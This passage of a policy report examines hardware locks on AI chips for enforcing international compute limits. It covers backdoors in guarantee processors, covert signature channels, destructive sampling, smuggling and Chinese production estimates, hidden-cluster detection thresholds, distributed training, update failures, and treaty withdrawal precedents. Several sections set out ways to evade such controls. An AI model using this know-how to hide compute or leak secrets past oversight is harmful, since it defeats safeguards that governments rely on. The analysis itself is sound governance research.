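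Suspicion can also be mistaken. Critics of DES, an earlier American standard, thought that the NSA might have planted a weakness in its unexplained tables of numbers. In the 1990s the public learned that the tables protected against a powerful attack that the designers had known about and kept secret. In both cases outsiders had the full design but not the reasons for particular choices, so they could not tell whether the designers had been honest.

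The closest precedent comes from arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets would need signed messages that the Americans could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered while studying the system that the signatures could carry hidden information.

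Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so the same message has a huge number of valid signatures. A rigged device can keep trying random numbers until the last ten binary digits of the signature encode the information to be leaked. This takes about 1,000 attempts, which a computer can make almost instantly. Ten binary digits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify one silo among 1,000. The Americans would have seen only a valid signature on a permitted message.

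A guarantee processor could leak secrets in the same way through the receipts it signs. At ten bits per receipt, it could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in 26 receipts. Designers could prevent this by choosing a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. The new quantum-resistant standard, ML-DSA, allows more than one.

### Open designs and joint designs

Aarne and Petrie doubt that rivals could rely on existing commercial security designs, even after an international review. Manufacturers hurry to get new chips to market, plan for attackers weaker than governments, and often build the security functions into other circuits that they want to keep secret. An open design would be a better starting point. Examples include OpenTitan, a security chip whose plans anyone can examine, and seL4, a small operating-system core that engineers have mathematically proved to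 match its specification.

Dual_EC_DRBG shows why publishing a design is not enough. Reviewers also need a reason for every choice, and where a design needs an arbitrary number, the states should generate it together so that none knows a secret about it. This is easier if rivals design the device jointly from the start, since each can object to a choice that the others cannot justify. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be most necessary for the sealed casing, because engineers understand physical defences less well than software and cannot prove them correct in the same way.

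One drawback of a joint design is that engineers from each side would learn exactly how the lock worked, and might notice a flaw and not report it. A state that later wanted to escape the agreement would have had its best people studying the lock for years. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to report flaws would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

### Two processors that must agree

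If rivals could not work together, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

If an American processor contained a hidden function that approved forbidden training runs, the Chinese processor beside it would still reject them, so the function would be useless. Exact matching would also expose a processor that hid messages in its signatures, provided both processors had to use the same random numbers.

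The arrangement is intended to stop either bloc from secretly permitting a run, but it gives much less protection against sabotage. If the American processor were programmed to give a wrong answer on a certain date, or after receiving a certain sequence of data, the two outputs would differ and the chip would lock. The Chinese processor could not prevent this, and either bloc could stop the chips this way. The states could limit the damage by having chips revert to a baseline ruleset after a disagreement. Investigators could then repeat the calculation on trusted equipment to find which processor was at fault, but by then frontier work might have stopped across a whole country.

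The circuit that compares the outputs needs protection too, and both blocs have to trust it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting it inside several nested casings, each made by a different bloc. They estimate that duplication might raise the extra cost of the security equipment from, say, 5% of the device's cost to 10%, which they think would be tolerable.

They also describe a cheaper exchange, in which each bloc makes the casings for the other's chips and so wants the casings it makes to be as strong as possible. The exchange would not work for the guarantee processors, because a bloc that made its rival's processors could plant a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict the rival's chips.

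### Opening one chip in a thousand

A factory can add a backdoor to a design that has none. Aarne and Petrie propose that international staff watch the production lines, that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, and that finished devices go to customers at random, so that a saboteur could not direct a bad batch to a chosen buyer. Inspectors would also take about one device in 1,000 for extensive testing. They would attack the casing to see whether tampering disabled the chip, and photograph the circuits of at least some samples in fine detail to compare them with the agreed design.

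If a batch contains *n* compromised devices and inspectors pick each device with probability *p*, the chance that they miss all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1,000 compromised devices and a sampling rate of one in 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of picking at least one is about 63%. Aarne and Petrie also give 63% as the chance of detection, but in a footnote they wrongly label the formula for it as the probability of picking none.

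| Compromised devices | Chance of picking at least one when sampling 1 in 1,000 | Chance when sampling 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 95% | More than 99.99% |

Sampling is therefore useful against cheating that needs many chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a state trying to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in ten days would need about 3,000 unlocked chips, which inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching. Sampling is almost no use against a state trying to steal a model's weights, because one compromised device may be enough, as Aarne and Petrie note.

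These figures also assume that inspectors recognise a compromised device when they pick one. If they notice the flaw only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices falls from 63% to 39%. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how someone could weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing the trace impurities in some of its transistors, without altering the wiring. The change would not show in an ordinary image of the circuits. Other researchers later found ways to see such changes with more specialised microscopy.

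Inspectors must choose the samples themselves, at random. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount allegations that the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

### What happens after the chip leaves the factory

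An update can make a device unsafe even if its design is sound and it was manufactured correctly. The American company Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in some of its firewalls, with its own value for Q. In 2012 intruders changed that value in Juniper's software, apparently to one for which they knew the secret multiplier. They seem to have taken over a weakness that someone else had made possible. Customers received the altered software through the normal update channel, and Juniper did not disclose the problem until December 2015.

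For AI chips, the obvious protection is to require every bloc to sign software updates, as with new rules. Each bloc could compile the published source code itself and sign only if it got exactly the same program as the others. But if one bloc took two months to review an urgent fix, every chip would stay exposed for that time.

| Remedy | Design | Manufacture | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | Partly, since reviewers can miss subtle weaknesses | No | Only if the states publish and review each update |
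| Joint design | Better, because each choice needs a reason | No | Only if all blocs approve each update |
| Two rival-built processors | Stops secret permissions but not sabotage | Stops secret permissions but not sabotage | Yes, with the same gap, if each bloc can update only its own processor |
| Destructive sampling | No, because a flawed design passes | Yes, against large batches | No |

The most convincing combination would be a joint design, random sampling by both blocs and unanimous approval of updates. Two processors would add protection where the states feared cheating more than sabotage. This would take years, so the states would have to start well before they needed the locks.

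None of these remedies fully covers the AI chip itself. Petrie and Aarne's design routes all of the chip's data through the guarantee processor, so the chip cannot secretly send information out. But a particular sequence of numbers, hidden in ordinary training data, might still make the chip fail, and the guarantee processor could not detect it. China could avoid that risk by using its own AI chips, but the United States would then have to decide whether to trust locks on chips it had neither designed nor made.

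## Chips without locks: existing stocks, smuggling and China's own production

Even a lock that both governments trusted would restrain only the chips that contained it. The AI chips now in data centres have no locks strong enough to bind a state. A government that wanted to break an agreement could use those chips, buy more from smugglers or make new ones without locks. China is the clearest case, because it has a large stock of chips, a busy black market and its own chip industry.

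### What China already has

Analysts usually measure stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, attributes about 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. It covers chips they bought legally or made themselves, but not smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by then, and is 90% confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The two figures add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China, with a range of 1.4 million to 2.7 million.

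ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two higher estimates. One analyst counted the supply and got 2.7 million, including computing that Chinese customers rent from Western cloud companies. A colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million. The second analyst had seen the first result and admits to a lot of guesswork, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because so little about them is public.

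China has a small share of the world's AI computing power by any of these estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese officials could therefore object that most of the world's unlocked chips are in the United States.

### The black market

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts by counting chips reported in indictments and the news to have left legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of these: the alleged Super Micro scheme, and chips apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Most of the allegations remain unproven. Epoch then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases, which raised the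 estimate to about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's black market by the number of chips each might sell, and gives about 700,000.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch assumes investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, with a middle value of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates of the number of smuggled chips were somewhat lower. CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

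Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted chips that reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power. That share might be tolerable under export controls, but it would be a serious gap in an agreement. At the speed assumed earlier, 660,000 H100s working together would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in just over an hour. Sellers have described orders of a few hundred chips, so the smuggled chips are probably scattered. They would also be among the hardest to find, because their paperwork is false or missing.

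### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and increasingly relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make their processors. In September 2026, Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would produce 1.5 million chips that year, up from 800,000 the year before, and that these would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expected from Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even 2 million Huawei chips would provide only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power. IFP puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of America's, according to the Hudson Institute.

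Analysts disagree more about quality. Epoch rates Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, at about half an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware places one version of the 950 between the H100 and its successor, the H200. The ratings may differ partly because they compare different types of arithmetic, since the 950 can work with very low-precision numbers that the H100 does not handle directly. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

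American and allied export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced chip-making machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. But SMIC could make far more processors than Huawei now uses. SemiAnalysis projected that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else.

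The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Epoch expects Chinese-made versions of such memory to supply only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. The rest use slower memory, smuggled memory or a stockpile of foreign memory that will probably run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

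These comparisons matter much less for a FLOP limit than for a race. If Huawei's 2026 chips performed as well as their specifications suggest, together they could pass 10^24 FLOP in 47 minutes and 10^27, the highest published cap, in 33 days. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. That would be far behind Nvidia but close to the whole world's stock at the end of 2025.

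### Chips that nobody has located

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They describe these as individual chips, but the figure is probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch gives almost the same number in that unit for the end of 2025. Public research had located facilities containing only 15% of the total. It had traced 15.7 million to a named company, but this doesn't establish where those chips are. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners.

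Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Smuggling complicates the count because Epoch excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese total, and some may still be listed under the company that originally bought them.

Enforcing an agreement can be divided into three tasks. States must prevent anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that are not monitored. Locks help with the first task, which is the focus of most published proposals.

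Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first, because smaller clusters of hidden chips give off weaker signs and can be put in more places. Inspectors can check each monitored chip, however small the forbidden run. New chips come from a few suppliers. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines. If tracking new chips failed, states could halt production.

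If states track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins and, probably, each time they lower the limit, because clusters that were once too small to matter would become dangerous.

### The ten-megawatt limit

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find AI data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of this size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers that would be unusual on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, with cooling units like those on many shops and offices.

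Electricity records have the same problem. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study that used software to classify satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better with informants and intercepted messages, but nobody in the study was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody could completely rule it out.

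Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia from the start of land clearing in October 2023. The researchers used the blur of turning cooling fans and, at one building, cars parked outside to infer that buildings were operating. As of August 2026, they estimated that the site used 170 megawatts and contained 81,000 H100-equivalents. But Huawei had not hidden the site, and construction began with an official ceremony.

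The limit also depends on how efficient the chips are. Huawei's chips at Horinger use about twice as much power for the same computing as Koopmanschap and Barten assume for H100s, so a 10-megawatt site using them would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. But Nvidia says its latest generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the one before, so more and more computing will fit into a building that satellites cannot recognise.

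A detection threshold of ten megawatts is sufficient to enforce a high cap on training compute but not a low one. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 79 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

### A smaller share of the same stock

Supporters of locks can reply that the industry is growing so fast that old chips will soon hardly matter. Suppose the world has 20 million chips without locks, every new chip has one from today, and the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year. After one year, the unlocked chips are 40% of a stock of 50 million. After two years, they are 16% of 125 million.

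This is real progress if the aim is to keep cheaters far behind everyone else. But the 20 million old chips remain unless they wear out or their owners scrap them, and they can train more capable models as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s and a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today.

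| Years from now | Unlocked share of all chips | Training time if needs fall 3-fold a year | Training time if needs fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 40% | 2.6 years | 48 days |
| 2 | 16% | 11 months | 19 hours |
| 3 | 6.4% | 3.5 months | 19 minutes |

The last column is an extreme case because it assumes the fastest estimate holds for three years in a row. But even at the slow rate, a cluster that posed no threat at the start becomes useful to a cheater within two or three years, while the unlocked share looks better every year. The cluster in this example is only 0.05% of the unlocked stock.

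An agreement could try to slow this progress by restricting research on better algorithms. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would need some restriction of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. This is conceivable because relatively few people can advance the frontier, but it would work much less well if researchers moved to uncooperative countries or if AI systems did the research themselves.

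### Training across many small clusters

Distributed training would let a cheater combine clusters that are each too small to attract attention. Each cluster trains the model separately and exchanges updates with the others occasionally instead of after every step. The draft treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities. If 100 clusters of that size could work together without losing efficiency, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. Communication delays would make this take longer, but AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce these delays.

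*The Closing Window* considers several responses. States could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters so that a large model would not fit. They could also lower the number of chips allowed in each cluster, which would mean inspecting many more small owners. Internet providers could look for the regular exchanges of data that training requires, although a skilled operator might disguise them.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried, because they doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model across a large number of home computers. They would exempt gaming chips from the rules but make them harder to use in large clusters. They also expect chips with guarantee processors to detect and block distributed training, but a cheater would use chips without those processors.

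### Stockpiles, factories and military sites

A government that expected an agreement could stockpile unlocked chips before it took effect. Chinese firms did something similar with high-bandwidth memory, accumulating more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch considers that enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. If governments announced that all chips sold after a certain date would have locks, buyers would have a similar reason to stockpile unlocked ones. A short notice period would limit this, but manufacturers need years to redesign their chips.

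A state could also avoid the locks by building new chip factories, known as fabs, though this would take longer. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could now build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. That may change if older, simpler chips become good enough. China is openly expanding its chip industry, so it does not need a secret fab, and SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own fabs. Without inspectors inside these fabs, other countries could not tell whether some chips were being made without locks.

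Military data centres may be the most awkward exception. A government might refuse to list chips that it uses for intelligence or weapons, leaving its rivals unsure how many there were. *The Closing Window* points out that even an honest state would still have to convince others. Satellite images, power lines and purchase records could give some reassurance without an inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting guarantee processors in military centres that have no outside connections. Only a short signed statement that the centre had followed the rules would leave the building. But the statement would cover only the chips that the military had agreed to equip.

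### Counting, converting and gathering the chips

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' sales records and any government registers. They expect it to cover most chips fairly easily, because a few companies own most of them. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Aarne and Petrie concede that a census could not rule out secret government data centres, especially as governments may be able to make companies falsify their records.

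A census would still be useful, because it would shrink the area that intelligence agencies had to search, but it would have to be almost complete. If it missed 1% of 20 million chips, the 200,000 uncounted chips, working together, could pass 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours and 10^27 FLOP in 145 days.

Aarne and Petrie hope that, after the census, manufacturers could recall some of the chips and fit them with guarantee processors, but they do not say how many. Adding a licence check through firmware would be quicker but, as explained earlier, too weak to stop a government. Both methods require owners to hand over or update their chips, and a cheating state would not do this with the chips it meant to use.

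Gathering chips into monitored data centres is more promising, because inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic can partly replace a lock. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments begin now to discourage direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large cloud companies, which would also make a later census easier. But small countries and companies would then depend more on the few firms that own the chips, and the host government would still control the building.

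Inspecting fabs addresses future chips rather than existing ones. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, inspectors would make random visits to check that production lines were not making unregistered AI chips and that registered machines were still where they should be. According to *The Closing Window*, tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. This is convincing for TSMC and its suppliers. Tracking chips made by SMIC and Huawei depends on China's consent, which may be harder to get while the United States is trying to hold back the same factories with export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any fab that states could not track, but they do not address how two rival powers would check each other.

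### Governing only the frontier

Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement does not have to catch every small cluster. Better algorithms help developers with many chips as well as those with few, so the best models should still come from large data centres. The owners of these models can use them to defend against weaker ones, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before an attacker exploits them. States would then need to govern only the "ever-moving frontier" instead of permanently preventing everyone from gaining a particular ability.

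This argument is strongest for an agreement that lets AI advance under shared safety rules, because a criminal group with 1,000 unlocked chips might then face defenders whose models are several years ahead of its own. The argument is weaker for threats where attack is easier than defence, which may include some biological weapons.

It also fits poorly with a ban such as the 10^24 limit, which stops the frontier from advancing. The states that obey the ban no longer pull ahead, while a cheater with old chips gets closer each year, much as the follower does in Gan's model. *The Closing Window* focuses on models that could cause a catastrophe or help build others that could, and a defender's lead may not be enough against those.

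Aarne and Petrie would let states tighten the limits on unlocked clusters if the models trained on them proved more dangerous than expected. Enforcing tighter limits would require searching for smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

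## When automatic enforcement misfires or a state wants to leave

Even if states found every old chip and put trusted locks on all the new ones, a software fault or a disputed accusation could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. A government might also decide openly, for reasons it thought good, to leave the agreement.

No state has been subject to a chip lock, but states have tried automatic enforcement in law. The best example is the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose drafters wanted United Nations sanctions to return even if a great power objected.

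### A penalty that no country could veto

Under the deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The Security Council, including Russia and China, endorsed the deal unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Sanctions normally need nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto them. Western governments feared that Russia or China would protect Iran with a veto if it cheated.

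Under the clause, a veto would therefore restore sanctions instead of blocking them. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing by an independent research organisation, describes the steps. A country in the deal that believed Iran was guilty of "significant non-performance" could take its complaint to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. If that failed, the country could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day period. The Council then had to vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions relief. If the resolution fell short of nine votes, or if a permanent member vetoed it, the old sanctions came back at the end of the 30 days without any further decision.

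The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal worked much like an expiring licence. Once a party to the deal had complained, Iran's sanctions relief would lapse unless the UN Security Council voted to renew it, and any permanent member could veto the renewal.

The United States was the first to try the clause, in August 2020, two years after it left the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it claimed a "fixed right" to use it because the Council's resolution had named the United States as a participant. Most other Council members disagreed, and the sanctions did not return.

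Britain, France and Germany tried again on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60% purity, against a limit of 3.67%, and had over 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. The three governments had to act before the deal's provisions expired on 18 October, and Russia would take over the Council's presidency that month. They offered Iran an extension if it readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran did not accept. On 19 September four members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months, and the 30 days ran out.

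### What the clause could not enforce

Russia, China and Iran refused to accept the result. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records their argument that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and had never completed the complaints procedure, so the Europeans' notification was "null and void". In their view, the matter ended on 18 October. The Europeans replied that they had started the complaints procedure in January 2020 and had followed the clause exactly.

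The clause could change the law without Russian or Chinese consent, but applying the law still required their consent because the Council's sanctions committee works by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), Russia and China blocked the committee's reports, an update to its list of sanctioned people and companies, and the appointment of eight experts to monitor the sanctions. They also said they did not consider themselves bound. On 17 September 2026, they vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate that 11 Council members supported, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel lost its mandate before it had any members. Two weeks later, the United States was seeking a new body to do the monitoring, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*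 (2026).

When the Council could not agree, sanctions returned by default. A year later it again could not agree, but this time the default was for monitoring to stop, and it did.

The clause still had some effect, because most Council members regard the sanctions as binding law, but it gave nobody control of the uranium. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The Associated Press reported that the stockpile included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

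A chip lock would not depend on consent in this way. If a licence lapsed, the chips would stop whether or not their owner thought the lapse was lawful. This would be an advantage if the accusation against the owner was sound, but a serious drawback otherwise. In 2020, Council members could ignore an American claim that they thought had no basis. If chips had been designed to stop on the order of any state named in the original agreement, they would have stopped before governments could argue about whether the United States still had the right to give that order.

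### An expired certificate and a faulty update

Locks can also stop machines when nobody has been accused of a violation. On 6 December 2018, a digital certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to mobile networks. A certificate is a signed file that vouches for a program or machine until a set date. Britain's O2 network, which served about 32 million people including customers of other brands, lost mobile data for most of a day. In Japan, SoftBank's customers lost service for nearly four and a half hours, until engineers went back to an older version of the software. The machines stopped working properly because a date had passed, without any attack or broken equipment. An expired licence is supposed to have the same effect.

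On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data update to its security program on customers' Windows computers. The program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automated checks had missed the fault because they also contained a bug. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so they could not download the correction. Technicians had to delete the faulty file from these computers one at a time, often after looking up the key to an encrypted disk. About 99% of the affected systems were back online after ten days.

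Chips that enforce updatable rules could suffer both kinds of failure, because they would need regular updates and would stop working without them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions of the software might expire after only a month so that engineers could correct faults quickly, but the chips would then need 12 renewals a year, any of which could go wrong.

Recovery would be harder too. SoftBank's remedy of returning to older software would not work on chips that block downgrades, and a technician could not open a sealed casing to delete a file. But Petrie and colleagues would separate the guarantee processor from the mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering, so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely. A bad update should then stop the chips without ruining them.

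### One fault in a million chips

Suppose a lock wrongly stops an average of one chip in 10,000 each day. If the faults are independent, a fleet of a million chips will lose about 100 a day, and very rarely more than 130. If each takes ten days to replace, about 1,000 chips, or 0.1% of the fleet, will be out of service at any time. Operators could cover this with spares. They already handle more frequent interruptions. At the rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a million chips would have about 540 interruptions a day.

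Now suppose the same risk comes from software that every chip runs. Each day there is a one in 10,000 chance of losing all million chips at once. The average loss is still 100 chips a day, but over five years (1,826 days) the chance of at least one complete shutdown, which no stock of spares could cover, is 1 − 0.9999^1826, or about 17%.

Recovery would also take much longer if it needed people on site. With eight chips in each server, a million chips fill 125,000 servers. If each server took 20 minutes to repair, 500 technicians working eight hours a day would need more than ten days.

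If each update went to 1% of the chips first, a faulty one would reach only 10,000 chips. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its failure. In an AI agreement, each state would have to update the same share of its chips at each stage. Otherwise, one state's chips might stop while its rival's kept running, or one state might keep the looser rules for longer. Staged updates would not prevent a failure like Ericsson's, in which the same certificate expiry date applied to every machine. Preventing that would require giving different batches of chips certificates with different expiry dates.

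A second, independently written program would not necessarily help, because in the design with two rival-built processors, a fault in either processor's program could stop the fleet.

### Failing open or failing shut

Designers have to decide whether a chip keeps working (fails open) or stops (fails shut) when an expected permission doesn't arrive.

| When no permission arrives | What a defector gains | What an attacker gains | What an honest owner loses |
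|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep running (fail open) | Full use of the chips, just by blocking messages | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Chips stop (fail shut) | Nothing, unless it can defeat the locks | A way to stop a whole fleet by disabling the issuer | All its AI computing until someone repairs the fault |
| Chips fall back on a baseline ruleset | Everyday uses only | A way to stop frontier work | Frontier work, but not everyday services |

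The baseline ruleset is the best of the three options for most purposes, provided that chips can identify everyday work. A lock that fails open hardly binds a state, and one that fails shut stops legitimate work whenever there is a mistake. The baseline ruleset would not have helped with a fault like CrowdStrike's, because a program that crashes cannot apply any rules. One solution would be to keep a simple, permanent copy of the baseline software in each chip and start from it after repeated crashes. The chip would then recover without regaining permissions that the states had since withdrawn.

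### Grace periods, people and exemptions

A grace period lets chips keep running for a while after their permission ends. One day would have covered Ericsson's failure in both Britain and Japan. But a defector would treat the grace period as part of the licence. In one day, a million chips could do 35 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, they could do only about a tenth of it in three days. With the lower limit, a grace period is safe only if the chips run under the baseline ruleset during it. Early warnings have no drawback, and operators who got one a month before a certificate expired would seldom need a grace period.

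Human judgement would help with accusations more than with faults. Three governments chose to start the snapback process in 2025, and they had 30 days to settle the matter instead. Similarly, a chip that detected a suspicious job might only report it, and officials would decide whether to renew the licence. But an official can also stop chips by failing to act. The agreement could require any issuer that refused a renewal to publish a signed refusal with its reasons. The chips could not depend on receiving the refusal, because a dishonest owner would block it, but other governments could use it to tell a deliberate refusal from an accidental lapse.

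An appeal could come before or after the chips stop. The Iran deal put its complaints procedure before the penalty, and Russia then argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) that the penalty was invalid because a complaint had to come first. Holding the appeal after the stop avoids that argument but leaves the owner's chips idle until the appeal ends. The states could let the chips run on the baseline ruleset during the appeal and set a deadline for the decision. They would also have to decide in advance what happens if the judges miss the deadline or cannot agree.

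Exemptions have worked better than anything else in the Iran committee. According to Security Council Report, the committee received 13 requests to release frozen assets and objected to none, even though Russia and China denied that it existed. Requests went through unless someone objected, whereas a report or an appointment needed everyone's agreement. States could apply the same rule to essential services, so that a hospital's licence would renew automatically unless someone objected within a few days.

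An agreement would need to limit the size of each exemption. Exempting 1% of a million chips would free 10,000, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in three days if the owner could connect them, while a hospital with 16 H100s would need five years. Small clusters with slow outside connections are therefore much safer to exempt than a percentage of the fleet.

### Treaties that states can leave

Most arms-control treaties let their members withdraw. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows a country to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. But the country itself judges whether those reasons are sufficient, and nobody can refuse the withdrawal.

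North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, less than two weeks after expelling international inspectors, it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon, and the treaty's members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. A longer notice period might have made little difference, since other governments did so little in the three years before the test.

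The Iran deal had no notice period, and the United States left it in May 2018 by announcing its exit. The Thor agreement of 1958 was closer to what an AI lock would need. During its six-month notice period, launching a missile would still have required both countries' keys. Afterwards Britain would have kept the missiles and the United States the warheads, so neither could have left with a working weapon that the other had helped to provide.

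The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter. MIRI's *Summary* lists a process for orderly withdrawal in Article XV, but Article XII allows sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks to stop a country from developing superintelligence. A country that had left could presumably face these measures too, so withdrawal would end its treaty duties without letting it build what the treaty forbids. This fits the draft's purpose, because its drafters believe that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. It also makes the right to withdraw much less useful to a government that wants to leave.

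### Leaving a lock on notice

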